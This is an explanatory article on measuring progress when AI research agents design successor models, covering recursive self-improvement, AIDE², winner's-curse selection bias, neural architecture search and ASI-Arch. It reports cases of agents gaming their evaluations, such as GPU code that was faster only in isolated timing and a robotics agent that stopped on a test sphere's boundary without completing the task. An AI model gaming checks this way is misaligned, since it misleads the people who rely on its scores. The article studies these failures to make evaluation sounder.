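# Measuring progress when AI systems design their successors

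## What is measured when an AI system designs another

AI companies now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. They use agents, which are language models that can run programs, read the results and continue from there. Agents write code, repair research software and run experiments. In some projects they also propose the ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026. AISI calls this growing delegation AI R&D automation. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A research agent is an AI system that carries out all four stages, proposing changes to AI systems, running the experiments and acting on the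 results. The successor is the model, architecture or agent version that it produces.

In what is now called recursive self-improvement, a system improves itself and the improved version carries out the next round. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently capable machine could help design more capable machines, and might be the last invention humans need to make. Definitions differ on how much of this must happen without people. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes a chain in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. AISI notes that the term often means full automation. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, require only that an agent modifies itself, keeps the changes and uses the updated version for both later tasks and further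 changes. Dozens of small systems meet that standard. None of the definitions requires a single program to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop can run through people, agents, automated tests and computers together, so long as the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

### The design loop

Most research agents work by trial and error, in a cycle that looks much the same whatever they design:

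1. The agent reads the record of earlier designs and their scores, and proposes a change.
2. It writes the change as code and fixes the bugs.
3. It trains the new model, or runs the new program.
4. The evaluation pipeline turns the outcome into a score. The pipeline includes everything between a design and its number: the training run, the data, the benchmarks, the checks and any judges.
5. A rule keeps the design or discards it. The simplest rule keeps whatever beats the best design so far, while other systems keep an archive and return to older designs.
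6. The agent starts again from what the rule kept.

AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, has one such loop inside another. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an inner agent that edits a piece of code, such as a script that trains a model, until it has spent a fixed sum of money. The inner agent sees a public score as it works, then submits one solution, which the pipeline scores on hidden data. The agent's grade is its average hidden-data score over many tasks. An outer agent reads the grades and rewrites the inner agent's code, and the system keeps a rewrite if its grade beats the best so far. In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites. The system kept seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

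A research agent can change several parts of an AI system, and only some of those changes reach the agent itself.

| What changes | An example | Does the designer change too? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A new way for a network's layers to pass on information | Not until someone trains a full model on the new plan and installs it in the agent |
| Training recipe | A different data mixture or learning rate | Not until someone uses the recipe to train the agent's own model |
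| GPU code | A faster routine for one operation on a graphics processor | Only in speed and cost, and only if the agent's model runs on that code |
| Harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code around a model) | A new rule for choosing what to try next | Yes, if the harness is the agent's own |
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Further training on material the model wrote | Yes, if the agent runs on those weights |

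*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 52 of them, the improvement loop changed part of the system running it. In 25, it changed a component that the system went on to use, and in 13 it improved something separate from the system.

The eight-day AIDE² run came close to recursive self-improvement but did not meet the definition above, in which the improved version carries out the next round. Each surviving rewrite became the agent to be edited in the next round, while a human-built agent, AIDE-human, did all the editing, using a stronger language model. In a later experiment, the developers had a discovered agent do the editing.

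### Three quantities under one name

Reports of "AI improving AI" may be about the quality of the successor, the ability of the research agent, or the pace of progress in a whole company or field. Successor quality is the successor's score on some set of tasks. Research ability is how much improvement an agent can produce from a given starting point with a given budget. Pace is the rate of progress, and AI R&D acceleration is the ratio of the current rate of AI progress to the rate in an earlier reference period.

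A successor's score does not reliably measure the research ability of the agent that built it, because the gain also depends on the starting system. Chen and colleagues show this with a small example. Two starting systems, A and B, both score zero, but any research agent gains 0.1 when it starts from A and 0.8 when it starts from B. If an early version of an agent works on A and a later version works on B, the recorded gain rises from 0.1 to 0.8 although the agent has not improved. It is just as easy to miss a real improvement, since gains shrink as a system nears the top of its benchmark. Running more rounds of the same loop does not solve the problem, because the agent and its starting point change together.

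It does help to run a swap test, which gives the earlier and later agents identical starting systems and the same budget, then compares their successors. Of the 26 studies in the census that claimed a better improver, 4 did this. One of them, MetaRSI, gained 7.2 points with its updated improver and 4.9 with the original. Srikanth and colleagues ran the test on AIDE², comparing the agent from step 47 with the human-built agent over three 50-step runs each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The step-47 agent had clearly improved at the tasks it was selected on, but three runs per agent were too few to show whether it had also become better at redesigning agents.

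Inferring the pace of progress from research ability is harder. Suppose coding takes half the time of a 100-day project and an agent makes it ten times as fast. The project still takes 55 days, a speed-up of 1.8, because waiting for training runs and deciding what to try take as long as before. Chan and colleagues raise a related concern that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering, and that it is unclear how far scores translate into productivity inside a real organisation. Automation can also increase without speeding up progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that more automation is needed just to maintain the current pace.

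*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reported preliminary evidence in July 2026 that agents could not yet do such research autonomously, but warned that AI might speed up AI research without that ability. Fast progress also does not prove that the agents are good at research, since a company can speed up its work by buying more chips or hiring more people. Any estimate of AI-driven acceleration at a company such as Anthropic has to separate these causes.

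### How a design gets its number

Research agents test individual ideas with proxy scores rather than by training a frontier model. To get these scores, they use a small model, a short training run, or a few test questions instead of thousands. Each shortcut can give misleading results. For example, a design that improves quickly early in training may fall behind later, and a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one.

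Code for graphics processors is a clean example because the proxy and the real goal are both easy to time. Srikanth and colleagues asked agents to speed up single operations, which the agents timed in isolation. The researchers then inserted the new code into the training of three neural networks, and counted it as reward hacking when the code was faster in isolation but not in training. AIDE²'s starting agent did this in 55% of 38 pairings of operation and training context. The final agent did it in 32%, which is much better but still too often to rely on isolated timing alone.

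Short tests give noisy scores. If a model can answer half of all questions correctly, its score on 16 randomly chosen ones has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. With 256 questions, the standard error falls to about 3 points. A six-point improvement on 16 questions is therefore almost no evidence that a design is better.

Training also adds noise. A random seed is the number that fixes a run's chance elements, such as a network's initial weights and the order of its data, and the same design scores differently under different seeds. With a research agent, chance affects both the successor's score and the search that produced it. A successor can score high by chance, and an entire run of the loop can do so if an early lucky find sends the search down a good path. Repeating the final test reduces the effect of chance on the successor's score but doesn't show how much the result depended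 on a lucky search, which requires repeating the full loop. The AIDE² run that its developers analysed most closely kept seven rewrites, while two further full runs kept two and four. Repeating the full loop is expensive and rare. Among the 90 studies of Chen and colleagues, 20 tested the results of two or more full runs on something other than the loop's own development score.

A score also needs a baseline for the new design to beat. The unmodified starting system is the easiest choice. A harder and more informative one is a simple method with a matched budget, meaning the same compute, attempts and feedback. If an agent makes a thousand attempts and beats a system that had one, the extra attempts may explain the difference. Of the 90 studies, 87% compared their system with a baseline, and 37% matched its budget.

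The last measure is the held-out test, whose tasks and results played no part in the search. A test can be hidden from an agent and still influence the search. AIDE²'s inner agents could not see the private grades, but the outer loop used those grades to choose between agents, so they are search scores for the outer loop. The held-out evidence for AIDE² comes from four outside benchmarks. On all four, the final agent beat the starting agent and matched or beat the human-built one.

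The choice of grader matters as much as the choice of questions. In a self-play experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, the share of answers accepted by the model's own judge rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy against hidden correct answers stayed at 0.20. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers, so testing the model on new questions with one of those judges would not have exposed the problem.

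### Why the best of many looks too good

Even with an unbiased grader and a sensible proxy, a search can appear to find an improvement when there is none. Suppose a research agent tries *n* designs that are all as good as the baseline, with true quality *q*. Each gets the score *q* + *e*, where *e* is a random error with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Each score is right on average, but the agent reports only the highest one, which belongs to the design with the highest value of *e*.

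How lucky? Assume that the errors are independent and follow the bell curve, and measure them in units of *s*. The chance that one error falls below a value *x* is Φ(*x*), the area under the curve to the left of *x*. The chance that all *n* errors fall below it is Φ(*x*) multiplied by itself *n* times. That gives the distribution of the largest error, and its average is the expected false gain:

| Designs tried | Expected false gain of the best |
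|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5*s* |
| 100 | 2.5*s* |
| 1,773 | 3.4*s* |

The last row uses the number of experiments in ASI-Arch, a 2025 project in which a research agent designed language-model architectures. If *s* is one percentage point, a search of that size would show a gain of 3.4 points even if it found no real improvement. The gap between the winner's score and its true quality is called selection bias, or the winner's curse. It keeps growing, though slowly, as *n* increases, and an agent that works quickly and without breaks makes *n* large.

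Scoring the winner again, on new questions and with a new seed, gives a second score of *q* + *e*′. The error *e*′ had no influence on the choice of winner, so it averages zero, and the expected score falls back to *q* however many designs the agent tried. Once someone uses the new test to choose between two finalists, however, its errors affect the selection and the bias starts to build again.

Luck can also produce what looks like steady progress. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a loop keeps every design that scores higher than the best so far, and no proposal is actually better than the starting design, it still accepts 4.2 "improvements" on average after 99 proposals. AIDE²'s three runs accepted seven, two and four. The comparison is rough because some of AIDE²'s proposals crashed and others were surely worse than the designs they would have replaced, which makes lucky wins rarer.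 Still, a series of accepted rewrites is poor evidence of progress by itself, so the case for AIDE² has to rest on the outside benchmarks.

Designs differ in true quality, so some of the winner's lead is usually real. If true quality has standard deviation *t* across designs, and the measurement errors are independent with standard deviation *s*, the expected real share of the winner's lead over the average design is *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²). When *t* equals *s*, half the lead is expected to be real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this share in loops where language models rewrote their own instructions. With 16 test questions, it ranged from 1% to 51%.

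In whole runs of up to 20 rounds in the same study, the loop's own score exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when it reused 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it reused 256. In one experiment, a newer model started from an instruction that was already good. The loops' own scores rose by 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, as the theory predicts, but ordinary noise still put a single estimate off by about 6 points, so a fresh test also needs to be large.

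The effect is far smaller elsewhere. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examined automated searches for machine-learning models on 58 datasets and found a bias of 0.11 points after two candidates and 0.27 after eighty, about a fifth of what a simple noise formula allowed. One reason to expect a smaller bias is that competing designs are usually tested on the same questions. An easy set of questions raises all their scores together without changing the ranking, so only noise that differs between designs can produce a false winner. Even a small bias can exceed a small gain, however. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the leading score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, was 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

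### Three questions for every case

Showing convincingly that a gain is real requires fresh tasks, more than one seed and a baseline with a matched budget. If the claim is about the research agent and not only its successor, it also requires a swap test.

A design can bring a real gain without being new, because it may recombine techniques already in the literature. AIDE²'s final agent, for example, replaced its greedy search with UCB1, a 2002 rule that divides trials between promising and neglected options. Putting an old rule in the right place is useful engineering, but it is weaker evidence that research agents can invent than an unfamiliar method would be.

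A higher score may not hold up under another evaluation pipeline, because some solutions are evaluator exploits, which raise the score through a fault in the pipeline without doing the task any better. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics loop that accepted a new skill only after replays, paired trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. Its test for reaching an object used a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the surface of the sphere. The changes kept passing the tests, but the robot never completed the target task in 123 rounds.

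## Neural architecture search and the random baseline

Simpler programs were designing neural networks years before language models could write research code. Neural architecture search, or NAS, automates the choice of a network's operations, their sizes and the connections between them. Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018), in *Neural Architecture Search*, divide the process into three parts. The search space, which people fix in advance, contains every design the system can express. The search method picks designs from that space. The third part estimates each design's quality, usually through a training run, and returns the estimate to the search method. A strong final network may owe its score to any of these parts, or to the way researchers trained it after the search ended.

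### The first large search

Research on NAS took off after November 2016, when Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network to design others. Their "controller" writes a design as a list of choices. For each layer of an image classifier, it picks a filter height and width from 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, and one of four options for the number of filters. A computer builds the network, trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, and scores it on 5,000 others. After each batch of *m* designs, the controller's parameters move in the direction

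(1/*m*) Σ (*R*ₖ − *b*) ∇ log *P*(design *k*)

where *R*ₖ is the reward for design *k*, *b* is a running average of earlier rewards, and *P* is the probability the controller gave to that design. Designs that beat the average become more likely, and the rest less so.

The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time. After some tuning of the training settings, the best network misclassified 4.47% of the test images, compared with 3.74% for a DenseNet, a comparable human design. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand. This increased the network from 7.1 million parameters to 37.4 million and lowered its error to 3.65%, so its narrow win over the DenseNet depended on a change made outside the search.

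They made a clearer improvement in language. On the Penn Treebank, a small collection of English text, their network reached a perplexity of 62.4, against 66.0 for the best earlier one. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. They also repeated the search with random choices in place of the controller, and the controller found better designs. Later papers often gave random search a less fair test.

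### Sharing weights to save money

Early searches took thousands of GPU-days because they trained each candidate separately. In 2018, ENAS reduced this to about one GPU-day through weight sharing. It trains one large network, the super-net, that contains all the operations in the search space. Each candidate is a path through the super-net and uses the weights along that path, so it can be scored without separate training. DARTS, another popular method, blends all the operations, learns how much of each to use, and keeps the ones with the largest share.

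*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) estimates that evaluating one CIFAR-10 design takes four GPU-hours with full training and 0.8 minutes with weight sharing. But the shared weights are a compromise between many designs, so the design that performs best with them is not necessarily the one that would perform best with its own weights.

### Random search catches up

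In February 2019 Li and Talwalkar gave random search a fair test, using about as much computing as DARTS. Random search draws designs from the same search space without learning from their scores, then keeps the best. The ENAS paper had compared its method with a single random design, and the DARTS paper with 8 on one task and 24 on the other. Li and Talwalkar trained many designs briefly, trained the top quarter for four times as long, and repeated the process. This early stopping let them test over 300 designs on the Penn Treebank and over 700 on CIFAR-10.

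| Method | Perplexity, Penn Treebank | Average error, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search, as the DARTS developers ran it | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% |

DARTS still beat early-stopped random search, but this better baseline removed about half of DARTS's lead on CIFAR-10 and most of its lead on the Penn Treebank. Adding weight sharing to random search closed all or nearly all of the remaining gap, though Li and Talwalkar had adjusted that method's settings by hand, step by step, until it caught up. The result was also lucky, since repeating the Penn Treebank search with new seeds gave a perplexity of 56.5 instead of 55.5, a larger difference than the one between DARTS and early-stopped random search. Most NAS papers reported only one search.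 Li and Talwalkar could not exactly reproduce any of 12 NAS papers that had appeared at leading conferences since 2018, because all lacked at least the random seeds.

The same month, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, gave the methods an easier test, in which each only had to beat one design drawn at random. They ran every method with ten seeds and trained all the resulting networks in the same way. On the Penn Treebank the random designs averaged 60.1, ENAS 59.9, DARTS 60.6 and a third method, NAO, 62.0. On CIFAR-10 all three methods beat the random designs, but by less than half a percentage point.

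### Good spaces and good training

If a random design does almost as well as a searched one, something other than the search must be producing the high scores. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (December 2019) tested eight methods on five image datasets to find out what. They ran each search eight times and compared the results with eight random designs from the same space, trained with the same recipe. They measured relative improvement, 100 × (*A*ₘ − *A*ᵣ) / *A*ᵣ, where *A*ₘ is the average accuracy of the searched designs and *A*ᵣ that of the random ones. This was negative in 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset. Only PDARTS beat the random average on all five datasets.

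The training recipe affected accuracy much more than the search did. Yang and colleagues trained eight random designs on CIFAR-10 with recipes that ranged from plain to elaborate. The elaborate ones added techniques such as blanking out patches of the training images, training for longer and widening the network. Accuracy rose by more than three percentage points from the plainest recipe to the fullest, whereas the largest gain from any search on that dataset was 0.69 points. With the fullest recipe, the best random design reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the best published result. Researchers who introduced a new search method together with a better training recipe could easily credit the search with the recipe's gain.

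The search space accounted for much of the rest. Most of these methods design only a small cell, and people decide how to stack copies of it into a full network. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space. The worst scored 96.18%, the average was 97.03%, and the best scored 97.56%. Even a perfect search among those designs would have gained only about half a point over the average, and some of that would have been luck, because changing the seed alone changed a design's accuracy by 0.13 points on average. Replacing the operations with deliberately clumsy ones shifted the distribution of scores by only 0.18 points, so most of the design that mattered was in the overall structure, which people had planned.

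The results are less damning for the search methods than they first appear, because testing a method in a space where nearly every design is good shows little about how well it chooses. To test the methods, researchers needed a space where designs differed meaningfully in quality and the best one was known.

### Looking up the answer

NAS-Bench-101, which Ying and colleagues released in February 2019, provided both. It is a tabular benchmark, meaning its creators trained every design in a search space and stored the results in a table. According to *FreeREA* (2022), its cells have at most seven nodes and nine connections, with a choice of three operations. That gives 423,624 distinct networks. The creators trained each one three times at each of four training lengths, for a total of over five million runs, according to *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025). *A Comprehensive Survey on Hardware-Aware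 Neural Architecture Search* (2021) puts the computation at 120 years on a single TPU, Google's AI chip. Once the table existed, a search method could look up a design's score instantly.

Everyone now had the same data and training recipe, so researchers could no longer mistake a better recipe for better search. They could also repeat a search many times and measure how far its result fell short of the best design. Yu and colleagues used the table to show how much weight sharing hurt the search methods. NAO's best design from ten runs ranked 19,552nd. About 4.6% of the designs in the table were better, so the chance that ten random draws would all be worse was 0.954¹⁰, or 62%. For ENAS, the chance was 7%. When both methods used accuracies from the table instead of scores from shared weights, the chances rose to 92% and 90%, which showed that the methods could find good designs when they had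 reliable scores.

Yu and colleagues compared how weight-sharing scores and real accuracy rank networks, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.195 on the full NAS-Bench-101 space, so weight sharing put about 60% of pairs in the right order, where random ordering would get 50%. In a small space of 32 language networks, the average tau was −0.004.

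Weight sharing did better in some settings. *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) found that weight sharing overrated designs with certain features. In one search space it favoured residual connections, which let a signal skip past operations, and this bias helped because those designs were better. In another space the bias made the early search do worse than random. *How Does Supernet Help in Neural Architecture Search?* (2020) found a clear advantage over random search where the two rankings agreed reasonably well, but also cases where the shared scores tracked a network's size more closely than its accuracy. *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann, 2021) tested 14 common practices for training the super-net and found that several made the ranking worse. With a well-trained super-net, simple random search again competed with complex methods.

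A perfect score on a tabular benchmark is evidence that a method finds good designs quickly, but not that it can invent new ones, because every answer is already in the table. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) added more datasets and supported more search methods, but its search space contained only 15,625 cells. A method searching such a table cannot propose a new operation or change the training recipe, and the benchmark does not test whether a design still works in a much larger network.

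### Human inventions fare no better

Gains from sources other than automated search also faded under a fair test. In February 2021, Narang, Chung and colleagues examined dozens of proposed improvements to the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* They rebuilt each one in the same codebase, kept the training settings fixed, and compared it with a standard model of 223 million parameters on language and translation tasks. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement.

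Most of the modifications that helped either were small, such as a different activation function (the simple formula applied to each number inside a layer), or made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase. Coding errors are unlikely to explain why others didn't help, since the inventors of six techniques checked the code and all approved it. Some ideas may have done worse because the settings were fixed. To test this, Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, but the standard model's was still lower, at 2.182. They concluded that many improvements probably depend on details of the code or task where they were first found.

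The pattern held for newer ideas and larger models. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (May 2026) tested 19 modifications in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. With that many tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. They therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, and two improvements survived. One of the two then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds. Seven promising modifications that did train at the larger size all beat the baseline there, but their ranking changed, and there was only one baseline run to compare them with. A small experiment may therefore show fairly well whether a change helps but be a poor guide to which change helps most.

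### What the searches achieved

NAS did produce useful networks. In the results that Li and Talwalkar collected, an evolutionary search produced AmoebaNet-B, which had a CIFAR-10 error of 2.55% with 2.8 million parameters. Shake-Shake, a human-designed network, needed 26.2 million to reach 2.56%. The language cell that Zoph and Le found also improved a translation system built for a different cell, without retuning. Learned search sometimes clearly beat random selection, too. In *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019), 20 designs from a trained controller reliably outscored 20 random ones at labelling the objects in images, including after longer training.

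Automated search has also contributed to language models. A 2017 search produced an activation function called Swish, which people later combined with a gate (a second signal that scales the first) to make SwiGLU. Llama, Gemma and other well-known model families have used SwiGLU or a close relative. The search deserves only modest credit, though. In tests by Narang and colleagues, Swish alone gave a slightly worse final loss than the standard function (1.847 against 1.838). SwiGLU reached 1.789, but the same gate with a human-designed function reached 1.792.

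*A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) points out that random search did well in search spaces already known to yield good networks. If a network drawn at random from a space classifies 97% of images correctly, the space's human designers have built a great deal of expertise into it, and people without that expertise can now use it. Designing such a space is a real contribution to automation, but the network's accuracy is evidence of what the designers could do.

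### When nobody writes the search space down

A language model that writes free-form code can propose designs that no one listed in advance. ASI-Arch's developers claimed to have moved beyond fixed search spaces in this way. A random baseline is then harder to define, because nobody can sample evenly from all possible programs, and most random programs would not run. The nearest substitute is to ask the same model for many independent designs, without showing it any results, and keep the best one found within the full research agent's budget. If the agent cannot beat that design, its feedback loop has not improved the search.

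A language model's habits also act as a search space. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) reports that language models often propose designs from a narrow set of patterns in their training data. An agent may therefore seem to search well when its first guesses were already good, just as almost any search in the DARTS space would give good results. Researchers can restore the comparison with random search by having the model write down the space. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model defines 10 to 20 slots with four to eight options each, which allows between a million and 10¹⁸ combinations. Researchers can then sample these combinations at random, although this tests only the search within the space, not the model's choice of space.

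Tabular benchmarks do not work for searches over programs, because no table can hold every program. Novelty is also harder to judge without a list of known designs to check against. *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026) filters networks generated by a language model by how much their code overlaps with earlier code. This catches copying, but the same network written with different code could pass as new.

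Differences in training and scores from short training runs are even more of a concern when an AI agent designs the model. An agent that edits a whole training script can change the learning rate along with the architecture, so a fair comparison has to train the old architecture with the new settings too. Agents also rely on short training runs, which can rank designs wrongly. When Li and Talwalkar retrained four DARTS designs, the one that led after 100 passes through the data was last after 600.

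## ASI-Arch and its 105 language-model designs

Unlike earlier searches, which chose from fixed menus, ASI-Arch uses language models to propose architectures for other language models, write them as code, train them and interpret the results. Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) introduced the system in July 2025 in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. The title refers to the Go program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol surprised expert players and proved strong. The abstract described ASI-Arch as the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research and reported 106 state-of-the-art designs. The current version, revised in October 2026, has a new title, changed claims and 105 designs.

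The same language models did the designing throughout, and none of the successors took part in later rounds. The claim is therefore about how good the successors are, and the system is not an example of recursive self-improvement.

### The design task

In a standard Transformer, attention compares each token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention replaces these comparisons with a memory of fixed size, and the work then grows only in proportion to the length. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a human design whose memory is a matrix *S*. For each token, the network computes a key *k*, a value *v* and a step size *β*, then updates the memory:

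*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *β*ₜ (*v*ₜ − *S*ₜ₋₁*k*ₜ) *k*ₜᵀ

The product *S*ₜ₋₁*k*ₜ is the value that the memory already associates with this key. The bracketed term is therefore the memory's error, and the update corrects part of it. Gated DeltaNet, a later refinement designed by people, first shrinks the old memory by a factor that depends on the current token, which lets the model forget. In *Gated Delta Networks* (2024), it beat DeltaNet at both sizes tested, 400 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

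### How the system works

The Researcher module proposes the designs. It picks a parent at random from the ten best designs so far, along with four further examples from those ranked 11 to 50. One language model then writes both the reasoning behind a modification and the code for it. To encourage variety, the system made its first 200 proposals without updating the list of best designs. It then updated the list after every 50 proposals.

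Each proposal has to pass a novelty check. The system finds the five earlier proposals with the most similar stated motivations, and a language model judges whether the new one is really different. Because the search compares motivations, an old mechanism with a new motivation may pass. Other checks look for code that needs too much computation or gives the network access to future tokens.

The Engineer module trains and tests the design. If the code crashes, the agent gets the error log and has to fix the code, so a good idea is not discarded because of a coding mistake. The Engineer also stops runs that take two or three times as long as comparable ones.

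Next, the Analyzer compares the results with those of the design's parent and siblings and tries to work out which change made the difference. It also describes the design's remaining weaknesses, and the system uses that description to search the "cognition base", a store of knowledge from nearly 100 papers on linear attention. For each paper, a language model had written one to three entries that pair a problem with the published technique for solving it. The matching entries are added to the record that the Researcher reads when it proposes later designs.

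### A score that is one-third opinion

The best designs are those with the highest fitness, which ASI-Arch calculates as

fitness = ⅓ [σ(Δloss) + σ(Δbenchmark) + *J*]

Δloss and Δbenchmark are the improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and benchmark score. σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep near zero and flat for large values, so a small improvement raises its value substantially, but making a large improvement even larger adds little. *J* is a score given by a language model, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

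The judge scores each design from 1 to 10 on its performance, complexity, efficiency and novelty. Its instructions place DeltaNet at 5 and Gated DeltaNet at 10. Raising the judge's score by three points raises the fitness by about 0.1, as much as raising one of the sigmoid terms from 0.5 to 0.8. Since the judge's input also includes the test results, performance affects all three terms of the fitness.

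Liu, Nan and colleagues included the judge to prevent reward hacking, which they expected from any search guided only by numbers. But a judge can also be fooled, for instance by a design that merely sounds innovative, and its influence grew as the search went on. Once most leading designs were well ahead of DeltaNet, the sigmoids shrank the differences between them, so the judge's opinion did more to separate them. *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, describes this as an intended shift from benchmark-driven exploration to "broader subjective refinement". The judge affected which designs became parents, but its scores are not part of the final benchmark results.

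### From 1,773 designs to five

ASI-Arch tested designs in small models first and moved the promising ones to larger models. The two versions of the paper describe the later stages differently.

| Stage | July 2025 version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with 20-million-parameter models | 1,773 | 1,773 |
| Designs that beat DeltaNet | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Designs retrained at 340 million parameters | About 400 | About 150 |
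| Designs called state of the art | 106 | 105 |
| Final test of five designs | 340 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |

The change in the third row matters because it raises the share of retrained designs that passed from about a quarter to 70%. The label "state of the art" is also stronger than the test justifies. To qualify, a design had to beat existing linear-attention models after training on one billion tokens, a small fraction of what a usable language model needs.

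The filters were not entirely consistent either. In the 2025 version, a design had to beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks in the first stage. SpectralContextMixer is one of the 106, yet at 20 million parameters its loss was 5.15, against 4.57 for DeltaNet, and its benchmark score was slightly lower than DeltaNet's.

### How much luck the first stage let in

To save time, the first stage used only 500 questions from each benchmark. Eight of the benchmarks measure accuracy. If a small model answers about 40% of the questions correctly, the standard error on one benchmark is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. Averaging over the eight benchmarks divides this by √8, giving about 0.77 points.

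If all 1,773 designs were equally good, the luckiest would score 3.4 standard errors too high, or 2.6 points, by the calculation given earlier. This is an upper estimate for this source of noise because all the designs answered the same questions, which tends to correlate their errors. If the errors of any two designs have a correlation of *ρ*, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to 1.9 points, and a correlation of 0.8 would reduce it to 1.2. Differences between random seeds would add to the bias.

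The 2025 version's results suggest that first-stage scores were a poor guide to performance at a larger size. HyenaMAFR had the highest benchmark score at 20 million parameters, 4.5 points above DeltaNet. At 340 million parameters it scored 2.2 points above DeltaNet, a margin slightly below the average for the designs called state of the art. Among 101 of those designs, the ten with the highest scores at the small size averaged 39.6% and the ten with the lowest averaged 36.4%. At the larger size, the same two groups averaged 43.45% and 43.36%.

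A three-point difference had almost disappeared. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem because it leaves out designs that failed at 340 million parameters, which may have been more likely to have poor early scores. Even so, a small model's benchmark score was almost useless for ranking the designs that passed.

Retraining at a larger size gives each design a new random seed, which removes much of the selection bias. The later stages are therefore much better evidence than the first, if their own comparisons are sound.

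### The final test

The table shows results for models with 1.3 billion parameters. Perplexity is measured on Wikipedia text (lower is better), and the other columns give average accuracy in percent. The search was guided by the eight benchmarks in the third column but not by the six in the fourth. Mamba2 is an efficient human-designed architecture from a different family.

| Design | Perplexity | Search benchmarks | New benchmarks | All 14 |
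|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 17.00 | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 16.84 | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
| Mamba2 | 16.66 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | 15.77 | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| HierGateNet | 16.65 | 56.59 | 45.40 | 51.79 |
| ContentSharpRouter | 16.05 | 56.44 | 45.19 | 51.61 |
| PathGateFusionNet | 16.18 | 56.62 | 44.63 | 51.48 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | 16.26 | 55.74 | 44.93 | 51.11 |

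The best design beats DeltaNet by 0.97 points. Xu, Mi and colleagues describe this as nearly three times the gain of the best recent human work, Mamba2, which beats DeltaNet by 0.34 points. This compares the best of five AI designs with a single human one. The five AI designs average 0.56 points above DeltaNet and 0.22 above Mamba2.

The human designs' scores help show how much such averages vary by chance, and so whether a lead of half a point is meaningful. Gated DeltaNet beat DeltaNet in the paper that introduced it, *Gated Delta Networks*, but scores 0.58 points below it here. Most of the deficit comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, on which Gated DeltaNet gets 53.98% in this table and 60.24% in *Gated Delta Networks*. In the 2025 test at 340 million parameters, DeltaNet did badly on BoolQ instead, with 52.23%, and Gated DeltaNet finished 0.78 points ahead on average. BoolQ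 accounted for more than half of the AI designs' 1.77-point lead over DeltaNet in that test.

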